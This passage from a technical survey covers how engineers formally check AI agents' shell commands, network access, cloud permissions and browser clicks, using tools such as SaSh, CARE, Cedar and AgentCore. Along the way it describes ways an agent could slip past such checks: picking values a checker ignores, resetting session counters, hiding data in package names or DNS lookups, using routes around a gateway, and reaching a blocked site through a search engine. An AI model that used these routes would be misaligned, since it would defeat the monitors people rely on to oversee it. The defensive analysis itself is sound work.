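Lazarek and colleagues collected 61 real programs with 116 documented bugs. SaSh found 97 within one second and 115 within a minute. ShellCheck, the standard tool for checking shell scripts, looks for suspicious patterns in the text. It found 42, even though the researchers counted any related warning as a success. The researchers then rewrote the programs containing those 42 bugs without changing the programs' behavior, for instance by moving a slash from one line to another. SaSh still found all 42, and ShellCheck found none.

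SaSh gave no false alarms on the repaired programs, but the researchers counted only warnings about the repaired bug. This shows that SaSh can distinguish a bug from its repair, but leaves open whether its other warnings are correct. The detection rate may also overstate how well SaSh finds bugs, because the researchers chose the kinds of bug it looks for by studying the same programs. Its results on new code are more informative. In 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes, it found 70 unknown bugs, which the researchers confirmed by hand. Maintainers had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing.

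Six of the 61 programs contain commands that Claude ran or wrote, including two that wiped a home directory. SaSh found all the documented bugs in these six and analysed each program in 0.12 seconds or less. It could therefore help catch an agent's honest mistakes.

SaSh missed only one bug, in a script that deletes a directory named by the user. It can't determine whether the user intended the deletion, and warning about every such deletion would cause many false alarms. A safety rule can supply the missing information. If Ana's rule marks /home/ana as critical, SaSh can look for deletions there.

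### Why a missing warning is not a proof

SaSh's way of avoiding false alarms also prevents it from proving that a script is safe. Let P be the conditions on one path through a script, and let A mean that a deletion avoids every critical location. The two kinds of check ask different questions:

SaSh warns if no values satisfy both P and A. A sound check passes the script only if no values satisfy both P and not-A on any path.

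Suppose some values make a deletion harmless and others make it disastrous. SaSh gives no warning, whereas a sound check refuses the script.

Lazarek and colleagues describe the repaired Steam updater as safe in every environment, but it deletes everything under the root directory if the script is there and a user in that directory types `./update.sh`. In that case `cd` succeeds and STEAMROOT is "/", which isn't empty, so the script continues to the deletion. The 2025 paper has a better repair, which works out the full path and compares it with "/".

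Few people would install Steam in the root directory, so the gap hardly matters for a well-meaning script. But an untrusted agent could choose exactly the values that SaSh ignores. A sound version would have to replace each optimistic assumption with a cautious one:

| SaSh's assumption | Sound replacement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown program changes nothing | It may do anything its permissions allow | The checker refuses `python clean.py` unless a sandbox confines it |
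| An unknown variable has a harmless value | It may have any value | The checker refuses most deletions that use one |
| A command succeeds or fails completely | It may stop partway | The checker has more outcomes to consider |
| Three rounds of a loop are usually enough | The loop may run any number of times | The checker needs a cruder model or a proof about the loop |
| Code that runs when a signal arrives doesn't matter | It may run at any moment | The checker refuses scripts that set up such code |

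Unlike SaSh, a checker for agents can look up the actual state, as a monitor does. For `rm -r "$out"/*`, it can read the value of `out`, list the directory and follow any links. It can treat each file as possibly deleted instead of listing every way the deletion could stop partway. When one part of a line depends on the output of another, some values are still unknown, so the checker can reject the line and prompt the agent to send its commands one at a time. This doesn't help with arbitrary programs, since no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will break a rule.

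### Checking Debian's installation scripts

The CoLiS project took a more rigorous approach than SaSh. Debian packages contain scripts that run with full control of the machine when someone installs, upgrades or removes software. Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues (2020) analysed all 28,814 of these scripts in *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages*.

The researchers translate each script into CoLiS, a small language with an exact definition. They then run it symbolically, treating the variables as known and the file system as unknown. They model the file system as a tree of directories, whereas SaSh uses a flat table. The specification of `rm /etc/rancid/lg.conf`, for example, has a success case in which the only change to the tree is the removal of lg.conf.

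Automated provers verified that this symbolic interpreter computes an over-approximation of the states a CoLiS program can reach, up to a fixed number of loop iterations and nested function calls. The proof doesn't cover the translation from shell to CoLiS, which the researchers checked by testing and manual review. Like SaSh's table, their command specifications ignore symbolic links within paths.

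The translator handled 77% of the scripts and rejected most of the others because they used features such as filename patterns. The researchers then tried 113,328 scenarios, such as installing or removing a particular package, and could run 40% completely and another 12% in part. Unsupported commands or options caused 71% of the failures. These scripts are simpler than much of what an agent might write, since most of their variables never change and none of their functions call themselves.

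The project reported 152 bugs to Debian. According to a later paper, *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts*, developers have fixed more than two-thirds of the reported bugs. Symbolic execution found only five of the 152, while simple checks of the scripts' text found 95. Becker and colleagues aimed to find bugs partly because they consider a real Unix-like system too complex to describe completely and accurately. Their results support the narrower conclusion that modelling the control flow of these scripts was feasible, but modelling the many programs they call was the main obstacle.

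### CARE

CARE, the system that Liu and colleagues presented in July 2026, estimates how risky a command looks instead of calculating its possible next states. It first puts the command into a standard form, for example by decoding hidden text and replacing tricks such as `$IFS`. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

> risk = 0.3 × command type + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × known attack patterns + 0.1 × structure

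CARE allows a command if its risk is below 0.15 and blocks it if the risk is at least 0.35. Between those thresholds, it blocks the command if there is strong evidence of danger, such as a write to a protected path, and otherwise sends it to a language model. In one example, a command that sets up a program to run when the shell exits scores 0.6 for its type and 0 for everything else, which gives a risk of 0.18. The language model classifies the command as dangerous and blocks it.

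Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. They compared it with simple rules, language models acting as judges, and safety classifiers, which are models trained to recognise harmful content. These are some of the results:

| Method | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw4Layer, a set of rules | 57.3% | 0.3% | 0.02 ms |
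| Language model as judge | 67.3% | 11.3% | 46 ms |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 82.3% | 45.9% | 17 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.3 ms |

CARE balances speed, detection and false alarms well, but it misses almost a quarter of dangerous commands. If 100 of an agent's 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would let about 24 through and block about 90 safe ones. In the version without a language model, lowering the first threshold to 0.10 raises detection to 96.8%, but that version then blocks 23.1% of safe commands.

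The results are worse on unfamiliar commands. On three other test sets, CARE blocked between 8% and 13% of the safe commands. The researchers also had a language model write 600 attack commands and ran them in a sandbox. Without any protection, 74.8% succeeded. CARE reduced this to 52.5%, while the version without a language model reduced it to 37.3%. CARE's language model had approved some commands that the scores alone would have blocked. The same model also wrote the attacks, which the researchers suggest may explain the approvals.

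CARE evaluates each command without the history of the session. An agent can download a file, make it executable and run it in three commands, each of which may look harmless. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using CARE with a sandbox.

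## Checking network reach and cloud permissions

When Ana's agent runs `pip install`, which downloads and installs a Python package, part of the effect happens on someone else's machine. Checking such a command requires information about which machines the agent's packets can reach, what the network protocol guarantees about the exchange, and what the agent's account is allowed to do at the other end. Engineers have formal models for each of these, but the resources they require vary widely.

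### Where a packet can go

Every packet's header contains the destination's address and a port number, which identifies a service on that machine. A firewall compares the header with a list of rules and applies the first one that matches.

Suppose Ana wants the agent's machine to reach one package server, at 203.0.113.10 on port 443, and nothing else. Her firewall has three rules:

| Rule | Destination address | Port | Decision |
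|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203.0.113.12 to 203.0.113.15 | Any | Drop |
| 2 | 203.0.113.8 to 203.0.113.15 | 443 | Allow |
| 3 | Any | Any | Drop |

An address has 32 bits and a port has 16, so there are 2⁴⁸ possible pairs, or about 281 trillion. Trying a million pairs a second would take almost nine years. A solver can avoid this because the rules translate directly into logic. Let M₁ and M₂ be the conditions under which a packet to address d and port p matches rules 1 and 2. Then:

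> Allow(d, p) = M₂(d, p) and not M₁(d, p)

Ana's rule fails if some pair satisfies this formula:

> Allow(d, p) and not (d = 203.0.113.10 and p = 443)

Both rules fix the same first 29 bits of the address, and rule 1 also requires the next bit to be 1. A packet that matches rule 2 but not rule 1 must therefore have 0 as its 30th address bit, which leaves the addresses ending in .8, .9, .10 and .11. The solver returns one of the three that Ana didn't intend, such as 203.0.113.8 on port 443. If she narrows rule 2 to the single address she meant, the solver proves that none of the 2⁴⁸ pairs of address and port satisfies the formula.

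Real traffic crosses several devices, some of which rewrite headers. In 2012, Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown introduced header space analysis, which treats each device as a function that takes a packet's header and the connection it arrived on, and returns the headers and connections it may leave with. Applying these functions in sequence to a whole set of headers shows everything that can get through. Their tool found all the forwarding loops in Stanford University's backbone network in under ten minutes, and checked reachability between two parts of it in 13 seconds.

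Later tools apply the idea at other moments. VeriFlow (2013) checks each change to a network's forwarding rules before it takes effect, usually within a millisecond, by re-examining only the packets that the change affects. Batfish (2015) works from configuration files, so an engineer can find a mistake before installing them. NetKAT (2014) is a small language for describing networks, with exact laws for proving that two descriptions are equivalent. In NetKAT, "no packet can get from the agent to the database" becomes an equation:

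> agent · (rules · links)\* · database = 0

The dot means "followed by", the star means any number of hops, and 0 is the network that drops every packet.

Reachability checking is among the strongest evidence that parts of a computer system are tractable to model. A packet header has a fixed number of bits, and a basic router only looks it up in a table. Firewalls that track earlier connections are harder to model because the model must include those connections. The answer is also reliable only if devices follow their rules and routes stay as modeled, and a failed link can change the routes.

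### What the protocol guarantees

TCP, the protocol that turns packets into a reliable stream of data, is much harder to describe than a firewall. Its standards are in prose, and programmers have often treated running code, such as the 15,000 to 20,000 lines of C in the BSD operating system, as the real definition. In the Netsem project, Bishop, Sewell and colleagues wrote a formal model of TCP in a proof assistant and compared it with recordings from FreeBSD, Linux and Windows XP. They found several bugs and many differences between the three systems.

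Checking a recording against Netsem, the TCP model, took two and a half processor-hours on average, compared with a few milliseconds for SibylFS. A recording includes the packets and the program's calls but not internal events, such as a timer running out or the system taking a packet from a queue, so the checker had to guess these and go back when a guess failed.

Ana's rule about reach doesn't need this detail. If the firewall drops every packet to a server, how TCP would have handled them doesn't matter. The checker can assume that the packets the firewall allows may carry any data at any time. This assumption over-approximates TCP but loses almost no precision for this rule.

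Checking network reach isn't enough if Ana also wants the agent to install only what the package server sent. Someone who controls a router along the way could reply in the server's place with a package that deletes her files. TLS, the protocol behind https addresses, is meant to prevent this. The two machines agree on secret keys, the server proves its identity with a digital signature, and both sides then encrypt their messages and detect any alteration.

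Bhargavan, Fournet and colleagues verified miTLS, an implementation of TLS 1.2 that works with ordinary browsers and servers, in 2013. A later project verified the part of TLS 1.3 that encrypts and decrypts messages. Theorems about secure protocols typically have this form:

> chance of breaking the protocol ≤ chance of breaking the key exchange + chance of breaking the signature + chance of breaking the encryption + a small remainder

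The proof shows how to turn any successful attack on the protocol into an attack on one of the algorithms. Cryptographers believe the algorithms are hard to break because many people have tried and failed, but the proof doesn't establish this.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that this belief was wrong for some of the cryptography that protects the internet. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public or affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

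The announcement doesn't refute any proof about TLS. A verified implementation still handles messages in the right order and rejects malformed ones. But if one of the weaknesses affects an algorithm in the inequality, that algorithm's term may no longer be small, and the theorem would then guarantee little. How much it still guarantees depends on how hard the attack is, which the companies have not disclosed. They also haven't named the algorithms, so Ana can't tell whether the proof for her connection still guarantees much. Replacing an algorithm changes a term in the inequality, and engineers have to check that the proof still works with the new term. The new algorithms are also younger, so people have spent fewer years trying to break them.

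### What an account may do

A cloud service may offer hundreds of operations at one address, so a firewall that lets the agent read a file there also lets it send a request to delete one. The service checks an access policy for the agent's account to decide whether to allow the request.

Suppose Ana keeps her backups on Amazon's storage service under the name `ana-backups`. The agent's policy has two statements:

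| Effect | Operation | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Every storage operation | `ana-*` |
| Deny | `DeleteObject` | `ana-backups/*` |

Amazon's tool Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described in 2018, turns such a policy into a formula for an SMT solver. The unknown is a request r, with fields for the account, operation, object and circumstances such as the sender's address. Patterns like `ana-*` become conditions on text. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it:

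> Allowed(r) = AllowStatement(r) and not DenyStatement(r)

Ana asks the solver for a request that satisfies this formula, has the operation `DeleteObject`, and names something in `ana-backups`. The solver correctly finds none, but her query doesn't cover every way to delete her backups. If the service keeps old versions of each file, a separate operation, `DeleteObjectVersion`, permanently removes one of them. When Ana asks about every operation whose name begins with "Delete", the solver returns a request to delete a version of thesis.tex.

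Zelkova can also compare two policies by searching for a request that policy P allows and policy Q doesn't. If no such request exists, P is at most as permissive as Q. A customer can use this to check whether an edited policy allows anything the old one didn't, or whether strangers can read a stored file. By 2022, Amazon was running a billion solver queries a day for such checks. Few formal methods have had so much everyday use, but these queries cover only policies, and the solver can run out of time on some text patterns.

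### Cedar, a language designed for analysis

Zelkova had to work with an existing policy language. Amazon's engineers then designed a new one, Cedar, to make such questions easier to answer. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes policies that permit or forbid a principal (whoever is asking) to perform an action on a resource, under stated conditions. Cedar refuses a request unless some policy permits it, and one matching "forbid" policy overrides every "permit".

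To make analysis easier, Cedar's designers left out general loops and regular expressions, and they let a policy multiply a number only by a constant. Cedar allows groups within groups, but no group may contain itself, even indirectly. So the condition "team A is in team B and team B is in team A" can never hold. Without this rule, a solver could raise a false alarm based on two teams that contain each other. But if the formula applies the rule to all possible teams, the solver may never reach an answer. Cedar's translator therefore includes the rule only for the teams and other objects that the policies mention, which in this case are A and B.

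Cutler and colleagues proved by hand that, for questions such as whether two sets of policies are equivalent, the translation is sound and complete and the solver can in principle always decide the result. They described this as the first such result for a non-trivial policy language. A machine-checked version of the proof was still under way in 2024. On their example applications, translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average.

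The program that makes the real decisions is ordinary Rust code, which nobody has proved correct. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain how they check it against a formal model. The model is 1,673 lines long, about a tenth the size of the Rust code, and is written in the proof assistant Lean. They proved that the model has properties such as "forbid overrides permit". They then generate millions of random policies and requests, run both the model and the Rust code on them, and look for different answers. These tests run six hours a day on each part of the system.

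Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and testing exposed 21 more, including one in an outside package for reading IP addresses. This is conformance testing, as with SibylFS, but the conditions are much better because Amazon's engineers wrote both the Lean model and the program, so they can correct either one, and because each decision depends only on the policies, the data and the request. The Lean model leaves out the parser, which reads the text of a policy. If the parser misreads a policy, the program will enforce the wrong rule even if the rest of its code is correct.

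Cedar also ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. Disselkoen and colleagues give the example of a misspelled attribute, `pwner` for `owner`. An ignored "forbid" policy no longer blocks any requests. A separate validator catches such mistakes if someone runs it beforehand.

### Checking an agent's tool calls with Cedar

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, applies Cedar to agents in a service called AgentCore. A gateway sits between the agent and its remote tools and refuses every call that no policy permits. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the full release to March 2026.

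In an example from AWS, a customer-service agent asks to refund $450 on order 12345. The gateway turns the call into a Cedar request:

| Part of the request | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | `user-123` | A signed login token |
| Action | `RefundTool__process_refund` | The name of the tool |
| Resource | The refund gateway | The gateway itself |
| Context | Order 12345, amount 450 | The agent |

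If a policy permits refunds below $500 for this user, the gateway forwards the call. The agent can't use persuasion to exceed the limit, because the gateway evaluates the policy outside the AI model. But the agent chose both values in the last row. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, policies can refer to the caller's identity and the tool's inputs, and customers can't add other kinds of data. A policy can cap the refund, but it can't check whether order 12345 cost $450 or belonged to this customer. The airline's cancellation rule has the same problem. The tool itself has to make such checks.

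The first row again depends on cryptography. Someone who could forge a token's signature could act as another user, even though every theorem about Cedar would still hold.

Customers can write rules in English and have a language model translate them into Cedar. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the solver then checks the result for mistakes. It detects policies that always apply, "forbid" policies that completely cancel a "permit", and policies that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum".

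Comparing old and new policies is even more useful, because people easily misjudge edits. In one example, a policy permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited editions. Someone changes the exception to "unless they include limited editions and the quantity exceeds 200". The extra condition narrows the exception, so the gateway would now allow a discount on 73 limited-edition items, even though the edit looks stricter. The solver reports that the new policy is more permissive.

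These checks compare formulas with other formulas, so they can't detect when a consistent policy differs from what its author intended. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, for example, the English requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", while the Cedar policy requires `amount < 500`, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is harmless, but the opposite mistake could allow a forbidden action, and the checks would miss it too.

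### Rules about a sequence of calls

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't express a rule like "get approval before selling shares". InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (August 2026) describes Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can. A Dogwood policy can require an earlier event, count events or add up amounts. AgentCore now supports Dogwood.

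InfoQ repeats AWS's example of how easily such a rule can fail. A policy caps total transfers at $5,000, and the agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. If the policy adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three pass and $6,000 leaves the account. If one word is changed so that the policy adds up requests instead, the third request brings the total to $6,000 and the gateway refuses it.

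A solver could in principle find that error, but Cedar's analysis tools don't work on Dogwood's history conditions. AWS gives this as its reason for making Dogwood a separate language. *Soteria* shows that solver analysis can be combined with history conditions, but only for agents that write out a formal plan first.

According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, each rule considers only the history of one session, up to 24 hours back, and the caller supplies the session's ID. Starting a new session resets every count. An agent that can choose its own session ID could therefore make three transfers in three sessions and never reach the cap, so the program around the agent has to control the ID.

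AWS is trying to bring proof back to sequences of tool calls with a service called Greenlight. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that it was released in preview on 1 December 2026. Greenlight turns a company's written rules into formal ones and looks for gaps. Millward (2026) notes in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that these include combinations of access that permit something unintended. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson says that before the rules take effect, Greenlight's solver considers every order in which an agent could call its tools.

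AWS claims that the agent will always stay within its boundaries, which is more than the documented assumptions support. According to Dickson, the analysis assumes that tools report truthfully what they did, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling, and some checks end without an answer. Greenlight also examines only the gateway the customer names and doesn't check whether the agent has access to another.

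That last gap matters for every system of this kind. AgentCore's policies apply only to calls that go through the gateway, and an agent with a shell and a network connection may have other routes. The methods from earlier in this section can rule out some of them. A reachability check can show that the agent's machine has no network path except to the gateway, and a Zelkova query can show that the agent's own account can't use the cloud service directly. Together they would establish the assumption that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity for these routes.

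### What a permitted message contains

Suppose Ana's network passes every check and the agent can reach only the package server. The agent asks the server for a package whose name encodes a paragraph of her thesis. The address and port are right, TLS delivers the request intact, and the account has permission to download packages. The server replies that no such package exists, but the paragraph is now in its logs. Cowork's upload of a user's files to an attacker's account worked the same way.

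Most machines also need a name server, which translates names like example.com into addresses. If Ana adds a firewall rule that allows access to one, the agent can hide data in the names it looks up. The name server passes each query on to the server for that domain, so the data reaches a machine that the firewall formula correctly classifies as unreachable.

A proxy that decrypts the traffic can inspect the text, but it must also interpret it. In June 2026, AWS added content filters to AgentCore's policies for this purpose. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) says they help detect leaks of sensitive data and attacks hidden in messages. Cedar's theorems don't cover whether such a filter classifies a particular message correctly.

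The server's reply can also cause harm. Ana can use TLS to verify that a package came from the server, but the package may contain an installation script that empties her home directory. Her checker would find it just as hard to predict what a remote tool will do with a permitted request, because it would need a model of the server's software, which Ana usually can't inspect and the operator can change between requests.

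## Why browsers and graphical interfaces lack usable formal models

Many services give an agent no programming interface, only web pages designed for people. To use such a service, the agent looks at a screenshot or a text version of the page, then clicks, types and scrolls in a browser. Suppose Ana's agent is tidying her inbox on a webmail site and proposes a click 246 pixels from the left of the window and 1,023 from the top. A checker would have to predict what the click will do. Researchers have built formal models of many parts of a browser, but for other purposes.

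### What the existing models describe

Most of the models concern security between websites. If Ana has her bank open in one tab and a malicious page in another, the browser has to stop the malicious page from reading or controlling the bank's page. The browser's main defence is the same-origin policy, which restricts a script (a program that runs inside a page) according to the address of the page that contains it.

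*Featherweight Firefox* (Bohannon and Pierce, 2010) defines how a simple browser reacts to each input, in about 2,500 lines of code. It omits all security restrictions so that other researchers can add and compare their own. It also omits forms, redirects, timers, mouse movements and frames (pages embedded in other pages). The model represents a click as an event on a particular button, so anyone using it to model a click at screen coordinates such as (246, 1023) must first work out what is there.

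In *Towards a Formal Foundation of Web Security*, also from 2010, Akhawe, Barth and colleagues modelled browsers, servers, scripts and network requests in Alloy, a tool that searches a limited set of cases for one that breaks a rule. They examined five web mechanisms and found a flaw in each, including three that nobody had reported. Other researchers had earlier judged one of the five secure after analysing a less detailed Alloy model of it. Akhawe and colleagues chose not to model how a browser turns a page into pixels. The HTML5 standard alone has some 45,000 lines, and they expected a model at that level of detail to become unwieldy.

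*WebSpec* (Veronese, Farinier and colleagues, 2022) combines automatic searching with machine-checked proofs. It defines ten rules that the web should always obey and uses a solver to look for sequences of events that break them. The solver found two new flaws and eight known ones, five of them in older versions of the web.

One of the new flaws involves cookies, the small pieces of data that sites store in a browser. If a cookie's name begins with `__Host-`, only pages at one exact address should be able to set it. But if pages at shop.example.com and blog.example.com both use an old feature to declare that they belong to example.com, their scripts can access each other's pages. If the shop's page contains the blog in a frame, a script from the blog can then set the cookie through the shop's page. The browser accepts the cookie because it checks it against the shop's original address.

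Such searches can be slow. The solver took 52 days to find one attack with 13 events. When the researchers gave it ready-made starting states, it took almost two hours. They compare their model with the Web Infrastructure Model, which they consider the most comprehensive model of the web. That model has been used to analyse login protocols such as OAuth 2.0, but it exists only on paper, so a solver can't search it.

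In WebSpec, a script may make any sequence of the browser calls that the model covers. This resembles the havoc semantics in *Containment Verification*, and it suits checking rules that should hold on every website. It doesn't help predict what a click will do, because under this model any button in Ana's inbox could do whatever a script can do.

Jang, Tatlock and Lerner, in *Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification*, built a working browser called Quark. Its small kernel, 859 lines with machine-checked proofs, controls access to the network, screen and cookies. Quark also uses 969,109 lines of unverified code from the WebKit browser engine. The proofs show, for example, that a tab can access only its own domain's cookies through the kernel, even if an attacker has taken over the tab. They don't cover the same-origin policy between frames, and Quark doesn't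 support third-party cookies. The project took about six person-months, far less than seL4, because the proofs don't cover what happens inside a tab. When the user clicks, the kernel passes the coordinates to the current tab, where unverified code handles the click.

Other models describe the contents of a page. *A Certified JavaScript Interpreter*, by Bodin and Schmitt, covers JavaScript, the language of web scripts. Logical Hacking's *Formalizing the Core DOM in Isabelle/HOL* (2018) covers the document object model (DOM), the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page. Both provide a basis for reasoning about websites, but neither describes what a particular site does.

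*Automated Reasoning for Web Page Layout* (Panchekha, 2019) presents Cassius, which translates the rules of CSS, the language that controls a page's appearance, into formulas for a solver. On 3,651 conformance tests, Cassius's results almost always matched Firefox's, and the few differences came from known bugs in Firefox. *Verifying That Web Pages Have Accessible Layout* (Panchekha, Geller and colleagues, 2018) uses a tool based on Cassius to check whether pages stay readable across a range of window and font sizes. The tool found 64 errors on 62 professionally designed pages, with 13 false alarms. Cassius covers only part of CSS 2.1, an old version of the language. In *How Cassius Works*, Panchekha calls specifying these rules the hardest part of the project because it amounted to writing a web browser.

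### From a click to its effect

An engineer who tried to join these models would have to follow the click through five steps:

| What the checker has to work out | Closest existing model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which element is at (246, 1023) | Cassius | Newer CSS features |
| Which script the click starts | DOM models | The handlers that this page has attached to the element |
| What the script does | Formal definitions of JavaScript | The site's code, its current data and a fast way to analyse them |
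| What request the browser sends | WebSpec | How the script fills in the request |
| What the server does with the request | None | The server's code and data |

The layout step is easier for a checker than for Cassius, because Cassius covers many possible window sizes and a checker needs only the current one. The browser has already calculated the layout for that size and can report which element is at a given point.

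Knowing which element an agent clicks is essential, because coordinates have no fixed meaning. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent click only at (246, 1023). Depending on the website, its state and the screen resolution, that click could open an email or delete it. This is an extreme case of the semantic gap, since a system call at least names a file.

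Banning particular actions doesn't solve the problem either. Meng and colleagues tried to keep an agent off Hacker News by blocking direct navigation to the site, but the agent searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

The script is harder to predict than the layout because it can be any program. But a checker doesn't need to model the script, because it can let the script run and inspect each request before it leaves the browser. For example, Meng and colleagues point out that a certain request to GitLab, a code-hosting site, always means "add an SSH key", whichever button produced it. An SSH key lets its holder log in, so a rule could forbid that request.

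### What the server does

People know what GitLab's request does because they know how GitLab works. The browser generally doesn't contain that information. Two webmail companies could serve identical pages and scripts, so that the browser sends the same request when the agent clicks "Remove", but one company might keep the message for 30 days while the other deletes it at once. No analysis of the browser could distinguish the two, however detailed the model.

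A checker that over-approximates by assuming a server may do anything when it receives a request would prevent the agent from even typing a search into Google. Jang and colleagues describe how typing a single letter into Google's search box makes a script contact the server for results.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) sorts the effects of page elements into 13 kinds and has the same limitation. It classifies changing the page locally as reversible and sending a request as irreversible, but leaves submitting a form and following a link undetermined because their consequences depend on more than the type of element.

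### Who put the button there

Suppose Ana allows the agent to type her address only into fields that the webmail company provides. To check this rule, the model's state has to record who created each field. Pages often include scripts from advertisers and other companies, and the browser gives these scripts the same authority as the site's own code. Bohannon and Pierce criticised this in 2010, noting that a script's origin depends on the page that contains it rather than the address it came from.

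In September 2026, Iqbal measured the share of elements that third parties were responsible for on the landing pages of 1,270 websites. As each page loaded, added code recorded which script created or changed each element. Without these records, an element counts as third-party only if it is in a third party's frame or loads something, such as an image, from a third party. The average share per page was 10% by that standard and 22.7% with the records.

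The browser had therefore attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site. On one page, it treated a "Buy Now" button created by an advertiser's script as the site's own. It also misattributed 90.3% of the third-party elements that accept text, which are the ones that matter for Ana's rule.

The exact percentage depends on what counts as a third party. Iqbal identifies parties by their registered domains, but one company can own several. For example, Jang and colleagues mention that Facebook loads much of its data from fbcdn.net. Some "third-party" elements may therefore belong to the site's owner. On the other hand, the measurement left out some parts of pages, such as shadow roots, which are separate trees of elements attached to the main one.

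A more accurate model of the browser would make the same attribution errors, because under the web's rules the advertiser's button counts as the site's own. The checker needs extra information, which it can collect only while the page is loading, because scripts add the button then and it does not appear in the site's own HTML.

### Changes without notice

An installed copy of Linux stays the same until its user updates it, so a file-system model that matches it should stay accurate until then. But a website's owner can replace its pages, scripts and server code without telling users, so a model of the site can become inaccurate at any time.

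Some changes to a web page can be rechecked quickly. Panchekha verified in 35 seconds that every link on a blog post appeared on the screen, then changed one word to imitate a typo fix. The second check took 4 seconds because it reused most of the first. But before either check could run, a person had to divide the page into parts and write specifications for them. On eight smaller examples, one stage of this manual work took several hours per proof.

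Other changes leave no trace in the browser or elsewhere on Ana's machine. If the webmail company ends its policy of keeping removed messages for 30 days, the "Remove" button and the request it sends can stay exactly the same, but a model based on the old policy would now be wrong.

A page can also change between the check and the click. If a new email arrives and pushes the list down by one row, the coordinates that the checker approved now belong to a different message. A checker can avoid this particular mistake by approving a click on a specific element rather than at a set of coordinates.

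### What a screenshot leaves out

Some agents receive only screenshots. Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, uses information theory to show what a program can't learn from one. Let Y be 1 if the agent's task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let S be the visible contents of the current window, and let O be the screenshot. If success depends on something off-screen, such as a closed mail folder or a tab that nobody has opened, then:

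> I(Y; O | S) = 0

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much O reduces the uncertainty about Y, given that S is already known. Since O and Y are independent given S, so are Y and the verdict of any program f that looks only at the screenshot. Therefore:

> Pr(f passes and Y = 0 | S) = Pr(f passes | S) × Pr(Y = 0 | S)

Suppose a page displays "Saved", but in 10% of such cases the server has no record. If a program checks only the screenshots, 10% of those it passes will be failures, the same as if it passed them at random. A more capable image model would not improve this rate.

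This result is narrow because it depends mostly on the assumption. A "Saved" message can be good evidence that the server has the record, but the formula already includes that evidence in S. It implies only that studying the same picture more closely adds nothing. The program can get new evidence by opening the folder or reading the record back from the server.

The same problem affects a check made before an action. Let C(o) be the set of all states that could have produced the screenshot o. A sound check of action a then has to establish:

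> for every s in C(o) and every s′ such that (s, a, s′) is in T, R(s, a, s′) holds.

Suppose a screenshot shows three selected newsletters and a "Delete selected" button. In one state, these are the only selected messages. In another, the agent has also selected a letter from Ana's publisher, which is further down the list and off screen. Both states produce the same screenshot, so the checker has to refuse the click unless it can check the rest of the selection.

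### Desktop and mobile applications

Desktop and mobile applications usually have no DOM, but many provide an accessibility tree, which lists each control's role, such as "button", and its name so that a screen reader can describe the control to a blind user. Browsers build such a tree for web pages too. The roles and names make the tree a natural starting point for a formal model's state, but it is often incomplete.

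Developers sometimes forget to name a control, and the accessibility tree may then contain a button with no indication of its purpose. PLSE's *Improving our website's accessibility with static analysis + CI* (2024) cites a survey in which more than 95% of the million most visited web pages had at least one core accessibility failure. That figure includes failures other than missing names and excludes desktop applications, so it is only a rough guide to how common unnamed controls are.

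An accessibility tree can be misleading even when every control has a name. Iqbal notes that it omits hidden form fields, although the browser submits their contents with the rest of the form. Web developers can also create custom elements whose behaviour depends entirely on a script.

An application may draw its whole interface on a canvas, a blank area that a script fills with pixels. The DOM then contains one canvas element, however many buttons the user sees. Remote desktop software may give the agent even less information, sending only compressed video of another machine's screen.

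Local applications have an advantage over websites because a checker can still apply Ana's rule about /home/ana to a desktop program's system calls, whatever the program's buttons mean. Meng and colleagues make the same point about Android, where people can write meaningful rules for the interface through which apps request system services. Such rules don't help with an application that stores its data on a remote server, such as a desktop mail program.

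Layout models could extend to Android and desktop applications. Panchekha and colleagues designed their language for layout rules so that engineers could adapt it to Android and to the desktop toolkits Swing and Cocoa, which arrange their controls in trees as web pages do. Such a model would still describe only the layout of a button, not the effect of clicking it.

### Which obstacles could be removed

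A larger browser model could fill many of the gaps in the models of layout, the DOM and scripts, and building one is realistic. The longest of the four proofs that Veronese and colleagues wrote by hand has 348 lines, and AI agents have since written the proofs for all of xv6. But a larger model would be of limited use for checking clicks, because a checker can often get the same information by querying the browser or waiting for the request.

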